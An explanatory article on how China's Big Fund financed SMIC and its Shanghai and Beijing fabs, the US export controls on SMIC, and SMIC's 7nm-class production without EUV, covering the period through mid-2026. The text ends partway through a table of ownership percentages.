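# China's Big Fund, SMIC and the domestic production of advanced AI chips

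## The Big Fund, SMIC and their shared fabs, 2014 to 2020

The Chinese government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 to finance the country's chip industry. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, and its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The fund owns part of SMIC and part of the companies that run SMIC's factories. One of these factories, in Shanghai, has SMIC's most advanced production lines, and China's supply of domestically made AI chips largely depends on them.

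### How a chip factory works

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Its factories, called fabs, build circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, over hundreds of steps. Machines then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. A simple chip contains one die, while an AI chip may combine several. Advanced fabs use wafers 12 inches across, and the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. SMIC gives its company-wide totals in 8-inch equivalents, so each 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 wafers.

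Some dies on every wafer fail. SMIC's *20-F* for 2017, an annual report to the US securities regulator, defines yield as the percentage of usable devices on a wafer. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 640 dies of one square centimetre, and if there were 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of them would work. The same wafer has room for only about 90 dies of six square centimetres, a plausible size for an AI chip, and about 55% of those, or around 50 dies, would work.

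A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A lower number means denser transistors, and usually more computing from the same amount of silicon and electricity. The labels no longer measure any particular part of the transistor, and companies have some freedom in how they apply them. In SMIC's *2019 Annual Report*, each label also covers finer resolutions that fall before the next main node, so "0.25 micron" includes 0.22 and 0.19 micron.

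Lithography machines print circuit patterns by projecting light from a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print: half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the width of the cone of light the optics can collect, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193nm light and reach a half-pitch of about 38nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm light and reach about 13nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. A foundry with only DUV can still print finer lines by multi-patterning, which spreads one layer's pattern over several processing steps, but each extra step adds cost and can introduce defects. The 14nm generation,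 which SMIC had reached by 2020, does not need EUV.

### Why the state bought shares, and through whom

Most of the spending on a fab comes before it sells anything. SMIC spent about $2.5 billion on capital equipment and construction in 2017 and warned investors that its operating cash flow might not cover its plans. Once a fab is running, equipment depreciation is often more than half of its production costs, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

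China has used both loans and grants to support its fabs. Equity, unlike a loan, doesn't require a fab to pay interest while it is losing money. The shareholder waits for profits and absorbs part of the losses. Equity also gives the state board seats and shares it can sell if the fab succeeds, which a grant does not. But the state takes on the risk that the fab never earns a commercial return.

The Big Fund consists of three companies with separate capital. The percentages below come from SMIC's *关于订立中芯南方新合资合同及新增资扩股协议暨关联交易的公告* (2025), a stock exchange announcement that describes each company's backers.

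| Phase | Founded | Capital (billion yuan) | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | September 2014 | 138.72 | Ministry of Finance 36.47%; China Development Bank's investment arm 22.29%; China National Tobacco 11.14%; Beijing Yizhuang 10.13% |
| Big Fund II | October 2019 | 204.15 | Ministry of Finance 11.02%; China Development Bank's investment arm 10.78%; China National Tobacco and several regional investment companies, 7.35% each |
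| Big Fund III | May 2024 | 344 | Ministry of Finance 17.44%; China Development Bank's investment arm 10.47%; Shanghai Guosheng 8.72%; five large state banks, 30.81% together |

The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in every phase of the fund but never holds a majority. Much of the remaining capital comes from state companies and from cities and provinces that want their own chip factories. The third phase relies far more on the big commercial banks.

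Adding together the holdings of the Big Fund's three phases makes sense for tracing where the state's money goes, but not for assessing legal control, because each phase has its own rights. In 2020 eleven shareholders of Big Fund II also held shares in Big Fund I, some directors sat on both boards, and one firm, Sino IC Capital, managed both portfolios. SMIC nonetheless told its shareholders that nobody controlled both funds and that, under Hong Kong's listing rules, the second was not an associate of the first. By 2025 one of SMIC's directors, Huang Dengshan, was a vice-president of all three phases.

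### Shares in the listed parent

The fund invests in SMIC at two levels. At the parent level, it owns shares in the listed company, which give it a small interest in everything SMIC does. At the factory level, it owns stakes in individual subsidiaries, each with its own capital, board and production lines. Holdings at one level can change without affecting the other, so a single figure for "the Big Fund's stake in SMIC" can mislead.

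The fund's holding in SMIC itself began on 12 February 2015, when SMIC agreed to issue it 4.7 billion new shares at HK$0.6593 each, about 7% below that day's closing price (SMIC, 2015). The total was HK$3.1 billion, or about $400 million (Electronics360, *China Pumps Cash Into SMIC*, 2015). SMIC intended to spend the money on equipment, debt repayment and general purposes. The agreement also let the fund nominate one SMIC director (SMIC, 2015).

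China IC Fund's *Schedule 13D/A*, which Big Fund I filed in the United States under its formal English name, records how its SMIC holding changed from there. The subscription closed in June 2015 and gave the fund 11.6% of SMIC. In December it bought another 2.7 billion shares for HK$2.03 billion from a subsidiary of China Investment Corporation, the country's sovereign wealth fund, raising its stake to 17.7%. SMIC received none of that second payment because the seller was another state investor. New shares issued to other investors then diluted the fund's stake to about 15% by the end of 2017, slightly below the 16.23% held by Datang Telecom, a state-owned telecommunications group.

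In April 2018 the fund used its right to take part in new share issues, agreeing to buy 57 million shares for HK$608 million and $300 million of securities convertible into shares. By June 2020, after five years of support, it held 797,054,901 shares, equal to its old holding plus the new shares. This was 14.42% of the parent company, below its peak stake.

### Stakes in the companies that own the fabs

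SMIC North, in Beijing, was the earlier of the two main joint ventures. It was established in July 2013. SMIC and its Beijing subsidiary had agreed to supply 55% of its initial $1.2 billion capital, and two Beijing investment bodies the other 45%. Big Fund I joined in 2016, and its stake later reached 32%, while SMIC held 51% and Beijing investors held 17%. The plant makes older generations of chips, from 28nm to 65nm.

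The fund also helped SMIC North lease some of its machinery instead of buying it all. In 2015 SMIC, the fund and several other investors set up a leasing company, Sino IC Leasing. Under revised terms in 2017, the fund committed 3.5 billion yuan and SMIC 0.8 billion. Sino IC Leasing's subsidiaries leased machinery to SMIC North, and SMIC guaranteed the payments. The fund's ownership stakes in SMIC and the fab do not include this support.

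As well as funding fabs, the fund planned to invest in SJ Semiconductor, an SMIC venture that adds the tiny metal contacts connecting a die to its package. In a statement that SMIC released, the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, said the aim was a domestic supply chain running from wafer manufacturing through to packaging.

SMIC South, in Shanghai, matters most for AI chips. SMIC founded it in December 2016 as a wholly owned company to make chips using 14nm and finer processes. At the end of 2017 it had assets of only $209 million, mostly cash and balances with other SMIC companies. State funds agreed to invest in January 2018, on terms set out in SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transactions in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2018). The partners would raise the registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to pay in, from $210 million to $3.5 billion. SMIC would hold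 $1.7535 billion of this (50.1%), Big Fund I $946.5 million (27.04%), and a Shanghai city fund $800 million (22.86%). The partners estimated the total investment at $10.24 billion and aimed to produce 35,000 wafers a month.

Big Fund I would pay its $946.5 million contribution only if the Shanghai authorities approved a subsidy to SMIC South for at least five years. The subsidy had to be worth at least 4% of that contribution each year, or about $38 million. The central fund was therefore using its investment to draw more support from the city, which was already the main backer of another shareholder.

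### SMIC South's capital increase of May 2020

By 2020 SMIC South had a factory but little business, with 2019 revenue of about $9 million and a loss of $93.8 million. On 15 May 2020 the partners agreed to add $3 billion to its capital. SMIC would contribute $750 million, Big Fund II $1.5 billion and a second Shanghai fund $750 million. Big Fund I and the first Shanghai fund gave up their rights to subscribe, so their percentage stakes shrank.

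| Shareholder | Capital before ($ million) | Stake before | Capital after ($ million) | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 1,753.5 | 50.1% | 2,503.5 | 38.515% |
| Big Fund I | 946.5 | 27.04% | 946.5 | 14.562% |
| Big Fund II | 0 | 0% | 1,500 | 23.077% |
| Shanghai fund I | 800 | 22.86% | 800 | 12.308% |
| Shanghai fund II | 0 | 0% | 750 | 11.538% |
| Total | 3,500 | 100% | 6,500 | 100% |

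State funds supplied three-quarters of the new capital. They paid one dollar for each dollar of registered capital, which was close to book value, since SMIC South's owners had put in $3.5 billion and its equity was $3.39 billion. A private investor might have asked for better terms from a loss-making factory. SMIC's directors argued in *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020), a circular to shareholders, that the partnership would speed up advanced manufacturing and spare SMIC a large cash outlay. The planned total investment was $9.059 billion, with borrowing to cover what the shareholders did not contribute.

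The two phases of the Big Fund now held 37.639% of SMIC South directly, less than a percentage point below SMIC's stake. Big Fund I also owned 14.42% of SMIC and 10.53% of the first Shanghai fund, which added indirect interests of about 5.6 and 1.3 percentage points. This gave the Big Fund an economic interest of roughly 44.5% in SMIC South, compared with about 33% for SMIC's other shareholders combined.

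Despite its minority stake, SMIC kept control of SMIC South by contract. It appoints four of the company's seven directors, while Big Fund I, Big Fund II and the first Shanghai fund appoint one each. SMIC also nominates the chairman and manages daily operations. The four state funds together hold more than 61% of the capital and could outvote SMIC at a shareholders' meeting, but SMIC can veto certain material matters at its sole discretion. SMIC therefore continued to treat SMIC South as a subsidiary and include all its results in the group accounts, although the other owners still bear their share of any loss.

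SMIC can run the factory without the funds' agreement, but changes to its articles of association, changes to its registered capital and the entry of new investors require every director's approval, so a single fund-appointed director can block them. A separate supervisory board oversees the directors and managers and can review the finances. The two Big Fund phases jointly choose its chairman, the Shanghai funds choose two members and employees elect the other two. SMIC has since changed its standard description of the plant from "majority-owned", in the circular, to "effectively controlled", in its later profile on the Shanghai exchange's website.

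SMIC, the parent company, was also raising money in the same months. It planned to sell more than 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) of shares in Shanghai, with about 40% of the proceeds going to SMIC South, according to Caixin Global's *China Chipmaker SMIC Raises $2.25 Billion From State-Owned Funds* (2020). Demand was much stronger than planned for, and by July the expected total had reached about $6.55 billion, including 3.5 billion yuan from the Big Fund, according to Wccftech's *SMIC, China's Largest Semiconductor Foundry, to Raise Around $6.55 Billion*. The share price valued SMIC at 109 times its 2019 earnings, compared with about 21 times for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry. Private investors were plainly willing to back SMIC too, though state support may have been part of the reason they paid that price.

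The partners used the factory-level model again in December 2020, for a new Beijing company with $5 billion of capital. SMIC took 51%, the local state investor Yizhuang 24.51% and Big Fund II 24.49% (SMM, *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment*, 2020).

### What SMIC could make by 2020

SMIC South had capacity for 6,000 wafers a month at 14nm by mid-2020. SMIC (2020) listed low-end application processors (the main chips in cheaper phones), modem chips and consumer products among the uses. Customers were not using the capacity to make leading AI chips. SMIC also raised its planned capital spending for the year by $1.1 billion to $4.3 billion (SMIC, 2020).

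TSMC started volume production of its comparable 16nm process in 2015, about four years before SMIC's 14nm. It followed with 7nm in 2018 and 5nm in 2020. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, on a 7nm process, and SMIC did not yet have a 7nm process in production.

SMIC responded by expanding and moving to finer processes in the same building. It aimed for 15,000 wafers a month at SMIC South by the end of 2020 and 35,000 later, depending on demand. Both targets required much more foreign equipment. In December 2020, the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before providing SMIC with controlled American goods.

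## The Entity List and 7nm chips without EUV, 2020 to 2023

### The licence policy of December 2020

The listing took effect on 18 December 2020 and covered SMIC and ten related companies, including SMIC South, SMIC North and the packaging venture SJ Semiconductor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave two reasons in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). It cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology, and evidence that SMIC had dealings with organisations in China's defence industry that worried US officials. The notice does not describe this evidence.

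The licence requirement covered every item subject to US export rules. The office would presume denial for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes" (10nm and below, including EUV technology) and judge everything else case by case. SMIC's terms were milder than most, as 60 of the 77 organisations added to the list that day faced a presumption of denial for all items.

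SMIC denied doing any business with military applications, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC's Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses*. SMIC told the Shanghai exchange that it expected the blacklisting to have no major short-term effect on its operations or finances, but to significantly harm its research at 10nm and below (Reuters' *SMIC says US blacklisting will hurt its advanced technology R&D* (2020)). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2020) reported that SMIC also expected trouble building factory capacity for those nodes.

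The word "uniquely" left a large gap. A fab uses many of the same lithography, etching, deposition and inspection machines for several generations of chips, and a machine that can make both 28nm and 7nm chips is not uniquely required for 7nm. Two Republican lawmakers, Michael McCaul and Marco Rubio, pointed this out in a letter on 21 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020). Citing public comments by TSMC, they wrote that SMIC could reuse nearly 95% of the tools it needed from older generations. They wanted the threshold set at 16nm and "uniquely required" replaced with "capable of producing".

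The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reached a similar view in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Its industry sources said fabs sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between 14nm and 10nm. US companies also built many machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and some of these fell outside the rules.

EUV was almost the only technology that the listing definitely blocked, and American companies were not its main suppliers. Keeping it out of China depended on the Dutch government, which had reportedly reached an informal agreement with Washington in early 2020. DUV sales continued, and when ASML announced in March 2021 that it had extended a volume purchase agreement with SMIC to the end of the year, lawmakers wrote to the commerce secretary in protest (House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021)).

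In October 2021, Congress released data showing that officials had approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, more than nine in ten of the applications (Reuters, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*). The data covered 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, starting more than five weeks before SMIC's listing. The export control office called the period "an arbitrary snapshot in time" (Barnes Richardson (2021)).

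The $42 billion was also several times SMIC's planned capital spending for 2020, so it is a poor guide to what SMIC received. The Commerce Department noted when later figures came out that licences generally last four years and that exporters leave many partly unused (VnExpress). The approval rate is better evidence that the policy was permissive, although exporters tend to apply when they expect approval. But industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 officials typically denied applications for SMIC's most advanced facilities.

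### How DUV machines print 7nm-class patterns

The best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to widen the usable cone of light. Their half-pitch limit is about 38nm, so their minimum pitch (the full distance from one line to the next) is about 76nm. In practice, factories stop near 80nm. The densest layers of a 7nm-class chip need a pitch about half that.

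Self-aligned double patterning closes that gap by using the sides of each printed line as a guide:

1. The scanner prints parallel lines at an 80nm pitch, and an etching machine trims each line to a width of about 20nm.
2. A deposition machine covers the wafer with an even film, also about 20nm thick, which coats the tops and sides of the lines and the floor between them.
3. An etching machine removes the film from above. This clears the tops and the floor but leaves a thin wall, called a spacer, on each side of every line.
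4. Another etch removes the original lines. Two spacers remain for each one, so the pitch is now 40nm.
5. The spacers join in loops around the ends of the old lines. The scanner uses a second mask, the cut mask, to remove those ends and to break lines where the circuit needs gaps.

Quadruple patterning treats the spacers as a new set of lines and repeats the process, which halves the pitch again to 20nm. After n rounds, a starting pitch P becomes P/2ⁿ. The starting pitch need not be 80nm. In SMIC's later N+3 process, the fins (the ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current) are about 32nm apart. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, infers that SMIC printed lines 128nm apart and quadrupled their number.

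Each round makes the result more sensitive to small errors. After double patterning, every second gap is as wide as the original line, and the other gaps are whatever space remains. If the scanner prints an intended 20nm line at 22nm, the gaps alternate between 22nm and 18nm instead of all being 20nm. A second round adds its own errors to this unevenness.

The cut masks must also line up with the pattern below. A cut has to cover one line without touching its neighbours, so where lines and gaps are equally wide, it can miss by at most a quarter of the pitch. That is 10nm at a 40nm pitch and 5nm at a 20nm pitch, and any error in the size of the cut reduces the margin further. Tighter patterns also usually need more cut masks. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, calculated that quadruple patterning could print lines fine enough even for a 3nm process, but only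 with many cut masks and very restrictive design rules.

Each extra step lowers yield, and the losses compound. For example, if a process needs 50 more steps and each one ruins 0.2% of the dies, about 10% of the dies are lost (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90). The steps also occupy machines that could be processing other wafers. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the process cost at 5nm, so the total would rise by nearly 20%, not counting lost yield.

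The penalty is easier to bear at 7nm. TSMC's first 7nm process, in mass production by 2018, used no EUV. Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC raised its output to more than 100,000 wafers a month with the 1980i, a DUV scanner that ASML could still sell to China in September 2023. TSMC had therefore already shown that DUV could make 7nm chips in volume, but SMIC still had to show that it could run such a process reliably.

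### N+1 and a chip for mining Bitcoin

SMIC had been working on the problem since 2018 or 2019. By early 2020 it was comparing its new N+1 process with its rivals' 7nm processes. However, Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called reports of a true 7nm process incorrect. SMIC planned trial production for the end of 2020, according to TechInsights' *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*.

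In 2022, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a chip made with SMIC's 7nm process in a commercial Bitcoin mining machine (TechInsights, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). SMIC had been shipping the chip for a year, and early images suggested that the process was "a close copy" of TSMC's 7nm process (Manners (2022), *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*).

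Engineers disagreed about whether N+1 should be called a 7nm process. Its fins were further apart than those in TSMC's older 10nm process, and its gates and a key layer of wiring had the same pitch as TSMC's. But SMIC had shortened the standard building blocks of its circuits to six wiring tracks, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10nm process, and had narrowed the barriers between them. This gave N+1 about 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the density of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes. Jones therefore called it "7nm class". He also doubted that SMIC had simply copied TSMC, because the two processes differed in many of their dimensions and some of SMIC's space-saving features were more advanced.

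A mining chip was a modest test of the process because it needs little SRAM, the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor depends on, and is therefore easier to manufacture. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for TechInsights, Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be very limited.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government introduced China-wide controls that depended on what a factory made, rather than on what a machine was uniquely able to do. Officials would by default deny a licence for any item subject to US rules if the exporter knew that a Chinese fab would use it to make logic chips at 16nm or below. Near-blanket restrictions also applied if the exporter knew that a facility made chips but did not know how advanced they were. McCaul and Rubio had requested the 16nm threshold nearly two years earlier.

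These rules covered spare parts, software updates and maintenance as well as new machines, and they restricted the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. They were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14nm by making existing production lines hard to keep running. According to CSIS, the rules in practice prohibited all US shipments to SN1 and SN2, the two fabs on SMIC South's Shanghai site. SN1 made 14nm chips and SN2 made 7nm-class chips.

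SMIC's other factories could still buy American equipment for older chips. Suppliers had to check the intended use, for instance by getting a signed statement from SMIC, but could do little to track a machine after delivery.

The Netherlands and Japan had not yet introduced matching controls. Japan's took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, with deliveries under existing licences allowed until 1 January 2024. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose in the meantime, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS.

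### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020, when Washington extended its foreign direct product rule to the company. The rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology, had largely shut Huawei out of 5G phones.

TechInsights examined the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, which Huawei's HiSilicon subsidiary had designed. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process. Identifying features on the die pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer. TechInsights also measured the spacing of the gates, the fins and the lowest layers of wiring. The dimensions were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than 5nm, and TechInsights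 concluded that the chip was made on N+2, SMIC's second 7nm-class process.

The processor was the first commercial chip TechInsights had found that contained working SRAM and was made by a Chinese foundry on such an advanced process without EUV (TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*). SMIC had gone from making a specialised mining chip to making a full phone processor.

STEEL Team and colleagues later published dimensions of N+2 for comparison with N+3. These imply that N+2's gates are about 63nm apart and its tightest wires about 40nm apart. Double patterning can just reach a 40nm pitch, so SMIC could make N+2's wiring without quadruple patterning, which is harder.

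Abt explained that a teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made them. The conclusion that SMIC used no EUV therefore rests on its lack of access to EUV machines. Analysts also cannot work out the yield from a teardown, because dies that failed never went into phones. Estimating the manufacturing cost takes separate modelling, such as Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*. The number of chips SMIC could make was also unknown, and it soon became the main point of dispute.

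### Had the controls failed?

Patel and colleagues argued two weeks after the launch that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". They had a strong case, judged by the policies' own aims. The 2020 listing was meant to keep SMIC from making chips at 10nm and below, and the 2022 controls were meant to push China back further. Instead, SMIC had improved its 7nm process.

But they also wrote that the controls were not limiting China's manufacturing capabilities or capacity, which went beyond the evidence. SMIC still had no EUV machines and was roughly where TSMC had been in 2018. TSMC and Samsung had been producing 5nm chips since 2020. In 2024, Raimondo told CBS News that the controls were working because the chip was "years behind" American ones (Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). However, the controls may not have caused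 the whole gap, since SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC at 14nm.

The phone was also a poor test of the October 2022 rules, which were less than eleven months old when it went on sale. SMIC had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020, and its 14nm lines already contained nearly all the equipment that N+2 needed. CSIS argued that the controls had gaps and came too late. This explanation fits the 2023 evidence best, because it accounts for the high rate of licence approvals, the surge in imports from the Netherlands and Japan and the use of ordinary DUV scanners, without assuming that SMIC had found a new way of making chips or replaced American technology. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese suppliers together could make less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm fab needs.

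Republican chairs of four House committees put more of the blame on the Commerce Department. In a letter of 14 September, they and their allies called for full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, the withdrawal of all their licences and criminal charges against executives (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They wrote that the department had granted licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control. The 2021 data showed licences worth about $103 billion for Huawei and SMIC together, a figure that measured permitted rather than actual sales.

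Their suspicion that SMIC had broken US law had more support. The foreign direct product rule covered chips made for Huawei with American equipment, no matter when SMIC had bought it, and CSIS agreed that SMIC seemed to have violated the rule. The evidence of illegal equipment purchases was weaker. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC was buying tools for 28nm production and using them at 7nm. One of CSIS's industry sources called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", and others said that reports of complete machines being diverted were false, but nobody had published proof either way.

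### Could SMIC produce at scale?

Raimondo told a House hearing on 19 September that the government had no evidence that China could make 7nm chips "at scale" (Shepardson, 2023, *US has no evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes*). She did not say what volume would count as "at scale", and the lack of evidence three weeks after the launch did not show that the volume was small.

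Industry estimates that autumn suggested substantial production. One source told CSIS that SN1 and SN2 could together process 35,000 wafers a month and that about a third of this capacity was being used for 7nm chips. CSIS's sources put the yield at roughly 50%, and it assumed 550 Huawei chips per wafer in its own calculations. These figures imply about 38 million working chips a year, enough for the some 20 million phones with the new chips that Huawei expected to sell in 2023. Industry analysts reported a target of 60 million phones for 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors, which would require more wafers or a better yield.

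Yield was the least certain of these numbers. Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. For a die the size of the Kirin 9000S, the simple yield formula then gives a yield of 86%, or about 66 million chips a year from the same wafers. They acknowledged that the defect figure was hearsay but cited indirect support for it, since the transistors looked uniform in TechInsights' images and performance seemed to vary little from phone to phone. Their yield also does not subtract dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power, which may explain part of the difference from CSIS's 50%.

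Patel and colleagues also estimated what SMIC's first 7nm fab could produce once it was fully equipped in mid-2024. They assumed 15 immersion scanners, each exposing 165 layers an hour, and 60 such layers per wafer. That comes to about 30,000 wafers a month if the scanners never stop, or about 24,000 at 80% availability. The real figure could also be higher, because they deliberately chose a slow scanner speed and a high number of layers.

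The uncertainty about yield matters far more for AI chips, which have larger dies. If defects alone explained a 50% yield on the Kirin 9000S, SMIC would have about 0.65 defects per square centimetre, and only 2% of six-square-centimetre dies would work, compared with 43% at 0.14 defects per square centimetre.

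## New state money and changed shareholdings, 2024 to 2026

The Big Fund's third phase, founded in May 2024, has slightly more capital than the first two combined. It became a shareholder in SMIC South at the end of 2025, when SMIC and several state investors agreed to put $7.778 billion into SMIC South. Around the same time, SMIC agreed to buy out its partners in SMIC North, the Beijing plant that makes older chips. The fund's first phase accepted SMIC shares for its stake in SMIC North while selling other SMIC shares in Hong Kong.

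### SMIC South's capital increase of December 2025

SMIC South lost money in 2019 but made a profit of 3.67 billion yuan in 2023 and 3.93 billion yuan (about $550 million) in 2024, according to SMIC. The 2024 profit was equal to roughly three-quarters of the group's, although the two figures follow different accounting rules and losses at other subsidiaries may have lowered the group total. SMIC did not say how much of SMIC South's profit came from subsidies.

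The agreement of 29 December 2025 raises SMIC South's registered capital from $6.5 billion to $10.0773 billion. Of the new cash, $3.5773 billion goes into registered capital and $4.2007 billion into a capital reserve, which strengthens the company but does not affect the owners' percentage stakes. Investors therefore paid about $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital, compared with one dollar in 2020.

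| Shareholder | Stake before | New cash ($ million) | Registered capital after ($ million) | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 38.515% | 3,663 | 4,188.2 | 41.561% |
| Big Fund I | 14.562% | 0 | 946.5 | 9.392% |
| Big Fund II | 23.077% | 0 | 1,500.0 | 14.885% |
| Big Fund III | 0% | 1,832 | 842.6 | 8.361% |
| Shanghai fund I | 12.308% | 0 | 800.0 | 7.939% |
| Shanghai fund II | 11.538% | 835 | 1,134.0 | 11.253% |
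| Taixin Dingji | 0% | 1,215 | 558.8 | 5.545% |
| Xiandao fund | 0% | 233 | 107.2 | 1.063% |
| Total | 100% | 7,778 | 10,077.3 | 100% |

Both newcomers at the bottom of the table are also from Shanghai. The city's state assets regulator owns all of Taixin Dingji, and city and district bodies supplied nearly all of the Xiandao fund's capital.

Big Fund I and II contributed nothing, so their stakes shrank as the total capital grew. Even with the third phase's $1.832 billion, the Big Fund's combined share fell from 37.6% to 32.6%. The Big Fund supplied half of the new money in 2020 but less than a quarter this time. The three Shanghai investors contributed more, $2.283 billion, and SMIC's share of the new money rose from 25% to 47%.

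The Big Fund also owns part of SMIC South indirectly, through its shares in SMIC and in the first Shanghai fund. With these indirect holdings included at their mid-2026 levels, its total economic interest is about 37%, down from roughly 44.5% in 2020. SMIC's other shareholders now have about 38%.

The two older phases lost voting weight, but their share of SMIC South's net assets will rise from about $3.0 billion to $3.9 billion once all the new money has arrived. Their share will rise because the new investors agreed to pay a premium, at a price that valued SMIC South at about $14.1 billion before the new cash, or roughly 1.75 times its net assets in September 2025. The investors had to pay 40% by 31 December 2025, two days after signing, and must pay the remaining $4.67 billion by the end of 2026.

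SMIC's only stated reason for the increase was financial: to lower SMIC South's debt relative to its assets. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) reported that the money would mainly pay for technology development and more capacity. Both may be true, since a company with less debt can borrow more for equipment. But unlike the 2018 agreement, this one sets no target for wafers or machines, so the size of the injection doesn't show how much capacity it will add.

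TrendForce also reported that six large state banks were investing alongside Big Fund III, but no bank is among the eight parties to the agreement. Five of the six are shareholders of Big Fund III, and their combined 30.81% stake gives them an indirect interest of about 2.6% in SMIC South. The sixth, Postal Savings Bank of China, is not among the fund's named shareholders, though it could be one of the ten that hold less than 5% each.

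SMIC still has a majority on SMIC South's board. Big Fund I and II keep one seat each, and the second Shanghai fund has taken over the first one's seat. Big Fund III can nominate only a member of the supervisory board, even though it was the only phase of the Big Fund to contribute.

### The SMIC North buyout

SMIC agreed in September 2025 to buy the 49% of SMIC North that it did not own. Big Fund I sold its 32%, and four Beijing investors sold the other 17%. An appraiser valued SMIC North at 82.9 billion yuan, about twice its book value, which made the 49% worth 40.6 billion yuan. SMIC paid with 547,182,073 new Shanghai-listed shares at 74.20 yuan each, and Big Fund I received 357,343,396 of them. The deal closed in June 2026.

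The issue price was the lowest that the rules allowed. SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, a circular to shareholders, explains that the price had to be at least 80% of the average market price over 20, 60 or 120 trading days, and the parties chose the 120-day average, which gave the lowest minimum. When they settled the final terms on 29 December 2025, the shares were trading at 122.50 yuan, so the issue price was 39.4% below the market price. At that day's market price, the shares issued to the sellers would have been worth about 67 billion yuan, but the sellers cannot sell them until 23 June 2027.

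SMIC's other shareholders had reasons to accept this. SMIC North's profit rose from 585 million yuan in 2023 to 1.68 billion in 2024, and TrendForce said it could grow further because the equipment was ageing. Chipmakers usually write off machines over five to seven years, then keep using them with no depreciation cost. On 2024 figures, owning the other 49% of SMIC North would have raised the profit belonging to SMIC's shareholders by about 23%, while the number of shares rose by 6.8%.

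The purchase gives SMIC all of the plant's profits, which it can spend on new fabs elsewhere. Lu Kelin, a consultant quoted by Cao (2026), described the purchase as a response to SMIC's shortage of production capacity. That explanation is weak, because SMIC already controlled the plant and buying the rest of it adds no machines.

SMIC North's most advanced process is 28nm, so the buyout also gave the Big Fund no direct stake in 7nm-class capacity. The fund exchanged a large stake in one mature-process plant for a small stake in the whole group. Its new shares carry an indirect economic interest of about 1.7% in SMIC South, but no additional rights there.

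### How much of SMIC the fund owns

At 30 June 2026, Big Fund I owned 582,332,707 SMIC shares, or 6.80% of the company, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). These were the 357 million new Shanghai shares and 225 million older shares held through a Hong Kong subsidiary. Big Fund II held another 1.49%, for a combined stake of about 8.3%.

Several other percentages have appeared in filings. They differ in which shares they count and in what they divide them by:

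| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 14.03% | Big Fund I's new shares, as a share of SMIC's Shanghai-listed shares |
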